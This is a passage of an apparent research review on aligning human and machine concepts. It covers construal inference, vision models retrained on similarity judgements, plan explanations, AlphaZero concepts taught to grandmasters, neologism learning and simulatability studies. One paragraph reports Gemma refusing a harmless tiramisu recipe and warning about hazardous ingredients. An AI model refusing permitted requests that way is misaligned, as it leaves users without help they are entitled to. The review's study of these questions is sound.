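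The workers could also tell to some extent when the network would fail. They saw an input with the network's encoding of it and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the network would answer correctly. Half of the cases were failures. In three of the four tasks, workers using at least one of the notations gave reliably higher ratings when the network was right. The encoding could show them an error in advance. If the network puts a handwritten 1 in the region for 7, somebody who knows the keypad will expect it to answer "7".

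This is a forecast of behaviour, but it relies on seeing the encoding of the case in question. The workers also learned the keypad from examples, so the network used a diagram they could read rather than categories they already used.

### Working out what a person has failed to notice

A designer can specify a keypad in advance, but more often a machine has to infer how a person sees a task from what she does. Her actions depend on what she wants and what she has noticed. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how a machine that ignores what she has noticed can misread what she wants.

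In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

Suppose the observer watches Alice make three trips. On the first, the bakery opens onto the street and she goes there. On the other two, it is inside the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that people pick their favourite nine times in ten when they think they can reach both places. The observer wrongly assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked building. On that assumption, the probability of the three trips is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers fast food. Starting from even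 odds, the observer ends up 90% sure that she prefers fast food.

Another observer thinks there is an even chance that Alice doesn't know about the building. If she doesn't, she saw only one place to go on the last two trips, so they are no evidence of her tastes. The probability of her trips is then 0.9 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 if she prefers fast food. Averaging over whether she knows about the building gives about 0.45 and 0.09, so this observer is 83% sure that she prefers the bakery.

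Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified view of a task a construal. Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for the rewards *R* that best explain a path *ζ*, on the assumption that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world. Their version infers the rewards and the construal, *T̃*, together:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) ∝ *P*(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) × *P*(*R*, *T̃*)

They compared the standard and joint methods in simulated mazes. Dark blue blocks stood in the way of a pink goal and a yellow one, and some blocks had light blue notches that a traveller could walk through. Some simulated travellers treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, such a traveller preferred the pink goal but could reach it in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method inferred pink.

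In the behavioural experiment, 100 people watched replays of the same paths. For each traveller, they answered true-or-false questions about whether the traveller realised that the notches were open and whether the traveller preferred pink. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% inferred the preference correctly. In the hardest scenario, 70% did, well above the 50% expected from guessing. People's inferences about preferences correlated with the joint method's at 0.97 and with the standard method's at 0.76, although each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

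Rane and colleagues conclude that people reason about one another's construals, but their instructions weaken this finding. They told participants that the notches were hard to see, that some travellers might not pay attention to them, and that a goal could therefore seem out of reach, and then asked about the notches directly. The experiment shows that most people can take a construal into account once somebody has pointed it out, but not that they would think of it themselves.

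They also give a mathematical limit on how much worse a machine can perform if it ignores the construal:

gap ≤ *γR*ₘₐₓ / (1 − *γ*)² × mismatch

Here *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before, *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward, and the mismatch is the largest difference between the person's picture and reality. They read the formula as a warning that the gap can grow quickly. But the formula gives only an upper limit, which can be too high to be informative. A notch that is open but that the traveller believes is closed gives the largest possible mismatch, 2. With *γ* at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula then allows a gap of 180, although no two courses of action can differ by more than 20. The simulations are better evidence that the problem is real.

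The paper's title puts concepts before values, as the later position paper *Concept Alignment* does, but its method infers the two together. Alice's trip to the street-side bakery reveals her taste, and it also makes her ignorance of the courtyard a good explanation for the rest of her behaviour. The method also needs a list of possible construals. It had to consider only whether the traveller understood the notches. Rane and colleagues accept that real settings have countless more features, and that a hard-coded list like theirs would not be enough.

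### Teaching vision models which things belong together

Psychologists have collected many human judgements about ordinary objects. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used them to retrain several large vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Such models often place two breeds of dog close together, as people do, but capture broader relations less well. One model placed lizards near certain plants and fruits because their images shared colours, textures or backgrounds.

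The judgements come from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 objects. A participant sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. There are too few of these judgements to retrain a large network, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used them to build a teacher model that could pick the odd one out from any three pictures.

The researchers took an existing vision model and adjusted its vectors with a learned formula, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, until the similarities between the adjusted vectors predicted which of three images people would pick as the odd one out. A penalty kept *W* close to a plain rescaling, to preserve what the model already got right about near neighbours. The adjusted model, called the teacher, also learned how divided people were over each choice. On new sets of three images, it picked the same odd one out as people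 61.7% of the time. Because people disagree with each other, the researchers considered 66.7% the highest achievable score.

The teacher then sorted the pictures in ImageNet into broad clusters. A program repeatedly drew two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability that the teacher gave to each pair of being the most similar. Finally, each of the other models, the students, learned to reproduce these probabilities, a process called distillation. Training reduced the error

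*L* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a pair and *q* is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the three pairs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 picks the same odd one out but still has an error of 0.17, because it is too sure. A second penalty discouraged large changes to the student's weights.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models against new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people, at several levels of detail. The largest change came in triplets of broadly different things, where the models' agreement with the majority of people rose from 36–57% before training to 66–69% afterwards. Guessing would give 33%, and a single person agrees with the majority of the others only 62% of the time. A model can exceed the human figure by learning the typical answer, which each person sometimes departs from. For fine distinctions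 within a category, most models started at 46–58%, and after training they all scored 59–63%, a little below the human figure of 66%.

The student models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5, although the models had not been trained on response times.

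The changes often improved accuracy on tasks that involve no similarity judgements too. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four of the models on ten sets of pictures, giving them one labelled example of each class, and accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. It also rose for every model when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same classes. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong.

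These figures compare each student model before and after training, so part of the improvement may come from copying a capable teacher model rather than from the human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues made a better comparison for agreement with people. They showed participants cases in which a retrained model disagreed with a baseline that lacked the alignment, and every participant sided with the retrained model more often than with the baseline.

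### A gain that may not be gradual

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared the representations of 491 existing vision models, without retraining them, with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. Few-shot learning means learning a new class from a handful of examples. The models most like people were best at it, but the models least like people were second best, and those in the middle were worst.

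Their theory had predicted this U shape. Imagine that Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. She describes it by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat or a car?", and Bob interprets her answers in his own representation. If the two representations disagree on a fraction *ε* of such comparisons, each answer gives Bob

*C* = 1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

bits of information. With perfect agreement he gets one bit per answer. At *ε* = 0.1 he gets 0.53, at 0.3 only 0.12, and at 0.5 nothing. At 0.9 he is back to 0.53, because he can reverse every answer and be right nine times in ten.

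The low end of the theory therefore describes a partner whose judgments of similarity are reliably the reverse of people's. Vision models with little likeness to people probably have similarities that are unrelated to people's instead, which is the worst case in the theory. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that models of the same design tended to cluster. All the models in one family, BEiT, had very low likeness to people and learned well from few examples, so the low end of the curve may partly reflect the strengths of a few designs.

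The pattern was similar on the natural photographs that models tend to get wrong. On one of the three measures of likeness, the five most humanlike models were right 60% of the time, the five nearest the average 10%, and the five least humanlike 31%. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that making a model somewhat more humanlike could therefore harm it, and that engineers who can't achieve a close match might do better not to try. But comparing finished models can't show that a single model gets worse as it becomes more humanlike. Muttenthaler and colleagues did change individual models, and most improved, although some had started with little likeness to people.

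### Settling on a meaning during use

Training fits a model to the typical person and ends before any particular person uses it. Someone who asks for a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old" might imagine bold shapes and very little text, while an AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, September 2026) proposes a way to resolve such differences as they arise, without retraining.

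This framework represents each side's interpretation of a request as a frame. The frame lists the attributes that matter (colour, lettering, amount of text), the preferred value of each, how the attributes depend on one another, what limits apply, and which attributes take priority. A misalignment is a difference between the two frames in a particular entry. For example, they may give different values for the amount of text, or one may omit that attribute.

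Ordinarily, a user who dislikes the result writes "make it less childish" and hopes that the system changes the right thing. If the system displays its frame, she can correct the relevant entry directly. She might add the amount of text as an attribute, explain that "playful" doesn't mean busy, put readability above novelty, or suggest a children's museum poster as the model instead of a birthday invitation. Subramonyam and colleagues call these corrections "moves" and a structured series of them an "alignment game". Their framework is a design proposal rather than an experiment, and they illustrate it with examples from teaching materials, creative coding and argumentative writing.

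People also settle on shared labels, often without discussing them. Two people who keep referring to the same odd shape soon use the same short name for it. Psychologists call this lexical entrainment, and they call the pair's temporary agreement a conceptual pact. Bingham (2026), in *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data*, built a program that forms such pacts while playing a game in which a director describes abstract tangram figures and a matcher has to find them.

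The program takes the matcher's role. It turns each description into a web search, compares the pictures it finds with the figures, and keeps lists of agreed, possible and rejected pairings between names and figures. If several figures fit, it waits for another description. When it searched for the director's exact words, it did no better than guessing, at about 8%. After Bingham removed filler words and added cues such as "tangram figure", the program found the right figure from a single description 41.66% of the time, compared with 20% for people. It also needed 65% fewer utterances than people to reach a stable set of names.

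However, Bingham tested the program on recordings of conversations between people. He points out that this made the task harder, because the program couldn't ask questions. But the program may also have benefited from clarifications that the human matchers had requested. Those matchers could also wait or ask instead of guessing, which may help to explain their 20%. Above all, no director adjusted to the program. It learned which names the director used, but a pact requires both sides to adapt, so only a live test can show whether people would form one with it.

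### Lost information and apparent agreement

Fitting a representation to human categories might remove information that a machine needs. In a small example, Tucker and colleagues trained a network to arrange digits in two clusters, odd and even, which made individual digits hard to identify. People who looked at a point could tell whether it was odd or even 82% of the time, but they identified the digit only 30% of the time. Sucholutsky and Griffiths name protein folding and drug design as fields where human ideas of similarity are a poor guide and a representation should match physical laws instead.

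Muttenthaler and colleagues found no such loss in most of their tests. This may be partly because penalties kept both teacher and students close to their original state, so training rearranged existing knowledge more than it replaced it. But their tests use labels such as kinds of bird and flower. These are human categories, so the tests favour a humanlike representation and would not reveal the loss of a distinction that people don't make. Muttenthaler and colleagues also say that a perfect match may not always be desirable, because human judgement is flawed and varies between people and cultures.

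A network might also learn to match people's similarity judgements while its actions depend on something else. Suppose the engineer retrains the warehouse robot's network on odd-one-out judgements. It now places the worker and the visitor close together and the hanging vest far away, as people would. She then uses the old footage to train the layer that controls the brakes. The network still has information about vests, and vests predict every stop in that footage, so the brakes may come to depend on them again. The robot might then fail to stop for the visitor, even though its network places the visitor close to the worker.

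The gains in accuracy show that vision models can use the new arrangement, since a classifier that learned from one example per class usually did better with it. They don't show that any particular decision depends on it. Tucker and colleagues come closer to showing this, because the only input to the network's classifier was the position of a person's click, which determined its answer. The second stage of a bottleneck model similarly receives only the model's concepts as input.

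A displayed frame may not reveal the model's internal state, and Subramonyam and colleagues say explicitly that they don't assume it does. A system could list "bold shapes, little text" and generate the poster from something else. The user can test this by changing one entry at a time. If she puts readability first and the next poster is as crowded as the last, either the system isn't using the list to generate the poster, or its concept of "readability" still differs from hers.

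## Teaching people how the machine represents a task

If nobody can retrain the warehouse robot, a supervisor can still tell the operators that it stops for vests. They already know what a vest is, so one sentence corrects their understanding of the robot. Helping people is harder when their machine relies on a category they have never formed. Someone first has to find that category in the machine, then teach it to them without a word for it.

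### Choosing which mistakes to correct

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to a person's understanding of a robot. Their robots plan with an explicit model, which lists a starting state, a goal and the available actions. Each action has a penalty, effects, and preconditions, which must be true before the robot can act. The robot looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total penalty. A person watching has her own version of this model, and if it contains mistakes, the robot's best plan may look wasteful to her.

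Let *C*(*π*, *M*) be the cost of plan *π* according to model *M*, with an infinite cost for plans that don't work, and let *C*ₘᵢₙ(*M*) be the cost of the cheapest plan. The robot's plan is the cheapest in its own model, *M*ᴿ, but not in the person's, *M*ᴴ. A complete explanation changes *M*ᴴ into a new model, *M*′, for which

*C*(*π*, *M*′) = *C*ₘᵢₙ(*M*′)

Every correction has to agree with *M*ᴿ, which rules out convenient falsehoods. The best explanation on this account makes the fewest corrections.

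Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Suppose Fetch only has to drive to another spot, and the best plan is the one with the fewest actions. It plans to tuck its arm and then move. A person who doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm expects it to move without tucking first.

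| Model | Cost of "move" | Cost of "tuck, then move" |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's | Impossible | 2 |
| Person's, before the explanation | 1 | 2 |
| Person's, after the explanation | Impossible | 2 |

The explanation is one precondition she didn't know about, "moving requires a tucked arm". It rules out the plan she expected and makes the robot's plan the optimal one among those left.

She still doesn't know that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking lowers it. If she later learns only the first fact, the plan will stop making sense to her again, because she will think the robot needs a separate action to crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, which no further true correction can undo. For Fetch, this means telling her both that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

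Even a monotonic explanation can leave her with a wrong forecast, because the definition requires the robot's plan to be one of the lowest-cost plans in her model, but not the only one. With only those two facts, "crouch, then move" also costs 2, so she has no reason to expect tucking instead. But Fetch can't drive off after only crouching, because its arm is still out.

In computer tests, short explanations were often enough. The researchers made artificial "human" models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model. In two of three standard planning domains, one to three corrections out of ten made the robot's plan optimal in the corrected model. In the third, a delivery problem, it took four or five out of five. But finding the shortest explanation can be slow. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and nearly two hours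 when they differed in ten.

The tests involved no people. The method assumes that the robot already knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot can. A real robot would have to infer the person's model from what she does and says. There may also be several explanations of the same length. The theory treats these as equivalent, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, cites evidence that people value some more than others.

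### Explanations in the user's own terms

The vest detector has no list of preconditions to compare with a person's. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) extends this kind of explanation to agents with opaque representations. A user asks why the agent didn't do something else and gets an answer in terms she has supplied.

Suppose a Fetch robot ran on an opaque network and a user asked why it didn't drive off immediately. The user would label some situations as examples of "arm tucked", "battery full" or "aisle clear" and others as counterexamples, and a program would train a classifier for each term. The program would then simulate driving off from many different situations. If the robot once moved with a half-empty battery, a full battery can't be a precondition of moving. If "arm tucked" is the only term that was true every time the move worked, and it was false when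 the user asked, the program can answer that the robot didn't drive off because its arm wasn't tucked.

These classifiers recognise situations in the world and do not read the network's activations, so the explanation summarises the agent's behaviour in the user's words. It depends on her list of terms and on the situations in the simulation. If everybody in a simulated warehouse wore a vest, "person" and "vest" would both remain possible conditions for stopping. If she had no term for what mattered, every term would eventually be ruled out, and she would at least learn that one was missing. Classifiers also make mistakes, so the program needs a threshold for how sure it must be before it rules a term out. Sreedharan and colleagues say that the choice of threshold and the effort of collecting concepts need further discussion.

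### Concepts that only the machine has

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine knowledge as two partly overlapping circles, *H* and *M*. The overlap is the knowledge they share, *H* − *M* is the knowledge only people have, and *M* − *H* is the knowledge only machines have. An explanation in the user's own terms stays within *H*. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reproduces the picture and adds that careful inspection would probably show differences between people and machines even in the concepts they seem to share.

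AlphaZero taught itself chess without seeing a human game, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could read many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts in *M* − *H*, those the machine has and humans lack, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

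Before AlphaZero chooses a move, it plays out many sequences of moves and replies. This search produces a line that it prefers and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the preference, and that the network represents this concept as a direction in its activations. They look for a vector *v* that satisfies

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation at step *t* of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation at the same step of a worse one. If the plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way. Worse lines that branch off at later moves add further conditions. From the vectors that meet all of them, the program picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero. (Taken literally, a vector made entirely of zeros would win,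 so the program has to exclude it somehow.)

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This produced many candidate vectors, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Two filters reduced their number.

The teachability filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. A program collects prototypes, which are positions where *v* separates the preferred line from a worse one in the required way. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the finished version on fewer than 20% of these prototypes. It trains on some of the prototypes and is tested on the rest. In the examples that Schut and colleagues show, students learned a concept much faster from its prototypes than from random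 positions in AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, so they seem to have learned some general chess skill along with the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human ones. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games 7,857. A concept passed if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than an equal number from human games, however many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. The filter measures novelty against recorded human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a grandmaster might well understand an idea that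 seldom appears in those games.

### Four grandmasters

To teach the remaining vectors, which had no names, Schut and colleagues used puzzles instead of verbal explanations. They made the puzzles from the prototypes, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board.

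*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint of the study, thanks the four participants by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

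| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes that follow this pattern and add up to 11 must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain could still be significant, but counting the concepts that rose and fell gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

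The study had no control group of equally strong players who studied AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions before taking the same final test, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the concepts. The researchers made this comparison with networks but not with people. The grandmasters may have improved because they had learned to expect strange, slow moves from AlphaZero, or because the later puzzles happened to be easier. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the two tests, but with so few puzzles per concept, chance could still have made one test harder. They call the result a proof of concept and acknowledge that the study may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think that people who routinely search for such moves are less open to this.

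The players' comments make it more plausible that they learned something specific. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move, and then withdrew the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

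Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before any teaching but missed it in a puzzle afterwards. According to the preprint, players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments but chose a different one, which counted as a mistake. Schut and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. The test asked players to solve the puzzles rather than predict AlphaZero's moves, which matters for forecasting because a player who correctly predicted AlphaZero's move but preferred another would have lost the point.

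### New words for new concepts

Puzzles can teach people a concept without giving them words for it. Schut and colleagues describe one of their concepts as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify.

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. A new word is short, and people can combine it with words they already have. It also discourages them from assuming that they have found a human concept. Researchers once named part of a network the "sentiment neuron" because its activity correlated with how positive or negative a text was. Calling it *sentiment*ₘ, with the letter standing for "machine", would have reminded readers that it might differ from what people mean by sentiment.

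Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the obvious objection that ordinary language can describe anything, given enough sentences. But they answer that a long description is a poor substitute for a word, and ask readers to imagine having to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. This is a good argument for coining words, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, since it shows that our vocabulary is inconvenient for understanding AI rather than that it makes understanding impossible.

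In one of their early experiments, a small Google language model called Gemma scored its own answers to many questions, and the researchers trained a new word to stand for the kind of answer that Gemma scored highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* this kind of answer, Gemma refused to give one and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were in fact often the answers it scored lowest, so a person could learn from this response one kind of answer that Gemma rates as bad.

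Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more fully. A language model turns each word of its input into a vector, the word's embedding. The researchers add one new word with an embedding *e* of its own, and put the word into requests such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer." They pair each request *x* with an answer *y* that shows the concept, for instance an answer that is a single sentence long. In the simplest version, training adjusts *e* to minimise the average of

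*L*(*e*) = −log *P*(*y* | *x*, *e*)

and leaves every other number in the model alone. A version that also compares *y* with the model's usual answer generally worked better. As nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

Researchers trained words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They scored each word by how much it closed the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap. The word for long answers did worst, at 36%.

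They then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. It described the word trained on wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Gemma might have invented this description, so the researchers tested it with plug-in evaluation. They put the description into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. To get a fuller description, they gave Gemma a twelve-item questionnaire and had a stronger model condense the replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonyms that Gemma listed closed 39%.

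One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, also gave much shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a request for brevity with these models, although no person would read it that way.

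The example shows a limit of plug-in evaluation, which tests how a description affects a machine but not what a person learns from it. The full instruction for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the new word itself did. Yet it is an instruction to produce random words, strings of characters and truncated replies, with no mention of false statements. Someone who read it might expect gibberish and be unprepared for a fluent but wrong answer.

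Some of the synonyms may also reflect the new words' starting embeddings, which were copied from ordinary words. The new word for answers that overuse "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these had much effect in the plug-in test, so the test did reveal this error.

In follow-up work, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* that a model asked about a neologism sometimes produces a new word of its own, so the person has two words to work out. Hewitt and colleagues' models can process a new word in a prompt but can't generate it. Another follow-up, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), also trains the numbers that determine when a model produces the word, which would be necessary for a model to use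 the word in its replies.

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose a concept that people already had and taught it to the model. The study with grandmasters is still better evidence that people can learn a concept from a model.

### Learning cost, the number of concepts, and retraining

The grandmasters spent a good deal of time learning three or four concepts each, and how long a concept takes also depends on the learner. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what they can't quite do alone but can do with help. Schut and colleagues chose champions for this reason, and expect that other players might need different teaching. Their filter doesn't guarantee that a concept is within a person's reach, because one that is easy for an earlier version of AlphaZero may be hard for a person. The vest robot's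 concept takes almost no time to learn, and model reconciliation generally keeps learning time short by leaving out any correction that the plan at hand doesn't require.

A person might also need to learn far too many concepts. Schut and colleagues tested 13. In the late layer they studied, AlphaZero's games spanned 412 more directions than human games did. They treat the number of directions as only an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, but it suggests that 13 is a small sample. They also looked for one concept per plan, though a plan may depend on several.

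Hewitt and colleagues reply that nobody should try to learn them all. Biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system, but the map alone has not let them understand the worm. A useful word must be general enough to come up often and specific enough to be informative, so people would learn only the concepts worth the effort. They could also combine a few words to express many things. The later experiments tested this with three words, for answers that were short, that contained more numbers, and that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. The word for probable answers worked 67% of the time alone, but only 24% of the time when combined with the word for numbers. Combining words therefore reduces how much people have to learn, but they can't assume that each word keeps its full effect.

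A neologism's embedding fits one frozen model, and the same numbers may have a different effect after retraining. The experiments don't test this. The word "lack" did carry over from Gemma to Gemini, but it is an ordinary English word that both models had already learned, and the same company made both models. AlphaZero's concepts do change with training, since the researchers looked for ones that earlier versions had not mastered.

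If the next version of AlphaZero stops using a good idea, that may not matter much to a chess player, because the idea is still good chess. But it would be out of date for somebody who learned it in order to predict AlphaZero. Plug-in tests and puzzles could be repeated after each update to find out which concepts still hold. Where the machine has an explicit planning model, reconciliation can also keep people informed with less effort. If the operators understood the old version, the program can assume that they still have the old model in mind and tell them only about the changes that affect the new plan.

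## Whether people then predict behaviour better

An operator who has learned that the warehouse robot stops for vests should predict its behaviour better than one who thinks it stops for people. Researchers test this by asking people what a machine will do and comparing their answers with what it then does. The accuracy of these predictions is the machine's simulatability for those people.

### How researchers test predictions

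In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. For example, an operator looks at a photograph of an aisle and predicts whether the robot would stop. In counterfactual simulation, the person learns what the system did in one scene and predicts what it would do in an altered version. For example, the operator learns that the robot stopped for a worker in a vest and predicts whether it would stop for the same worker without the vest.

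To anticipate a robot's errors, a person must know what it ought to do as well as what it will do. In *Understanding Is a Process*, Blaha and colleagues argue that no single test can show that one agent understands another, because an agent can pass a test without having the intended knowledge. They conclude that researchers should probe failures as well as successes, which is a reason to run a separate test of whether people can anticipate errors.

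A sound study needs a comparison group that sees the same behaviour without explanations. If operators who have studied an explanation predict the robot correctly 80% of the time, they might have done just as well after watching it for an hour. The test scenes also have to be new, because otherwise operators could predict correctly from memory.

The explanation must not reveal the answer either. LIME, a widely used method, approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a weighted sum of a few features, and its display can include the predicted output. Someone who saw that display next to a test case could copy the answer.

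People can also score well by knowing the subject. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who always gives the right answer will predict 90% of its outputs without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by choosing test cases with a balance of correct and incorrect model outputs. With a yes-or-no output, giving the right answer every time then scores only 50%. They also required a prediction for every case, because a method that produces very specific rules would otherwise have an advantage on the few cases its rules cover.

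### Small gains in early user studies

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students made more than 2,100 predictions about neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or used personal data to classify people by whether they earned over $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again.

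Besides LIME, the explanations included rules that nearly always lead to the same output, a series of edits that changes the output, and a comparison with a similar known case, called a prototype. A fifth combined all four. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of 71%. Prototypes raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests, from an average of 63%. No other change was statistically significant, and no method reliably helped with film reviews.

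Even the two successes are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, some of which regroup the same answers, and about one in 20 would pass their threshold by chance. The students also always predicted without explanations first and with them second, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided the practice problem by testing each condition on different people. Its 1,150 online participants studied three batches of five pictures, each with a network's answer. Most participants also saw heat maps marking the parts of each picture that had most influenced the answer. After each batch, everyone predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without heat maps. A control group studied maps that highlighted eye-catching areas unconnected to the network, in case simply having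 a map to look at made people pay more attention.

The table below gives the average accuracy over the three rounds. Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of heat map, and the last column shows the one that worked best for each task.

| Task | No map | Unrelated map | Best heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% |

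The network that classified huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Participants already knew what snow was, so they only had to find out that the network used it. The leaf task was harder because non-experts had to learn to look at veins and edges, but several kinds of map helped there too.

Half of the fox pictures were ones the network had misclassified, and none of the maps helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the network distinguishes foxes by the shape of their ears, highlighting the ears in every picture doesn't tell people which shape goes with which kind of fox. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted areas looked similar in both classes. But they compared only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

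They also compared the maps' usefulness with a common measure of faithfulness, calculated by removing the pixels a map marks as important and recording how far the network's score falls. Maps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less, since people can see which pixels matter and still be unable to work out a rule.

Colin and colleagues describe another study in which people tried to find the features that biased a network's answers on artificial images. People did no better with concept-based explanations or altered examples than with no explanation. This is only indirect evidence about prediction, because people had to identify features rather than predict outputs. In later experiments with CW-Net, the concept layer for self-driving cars, people who saw its concepts reportedly made better predictions.

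### Predicting an output without noticing that it is wrong

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when it is wrong. It reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

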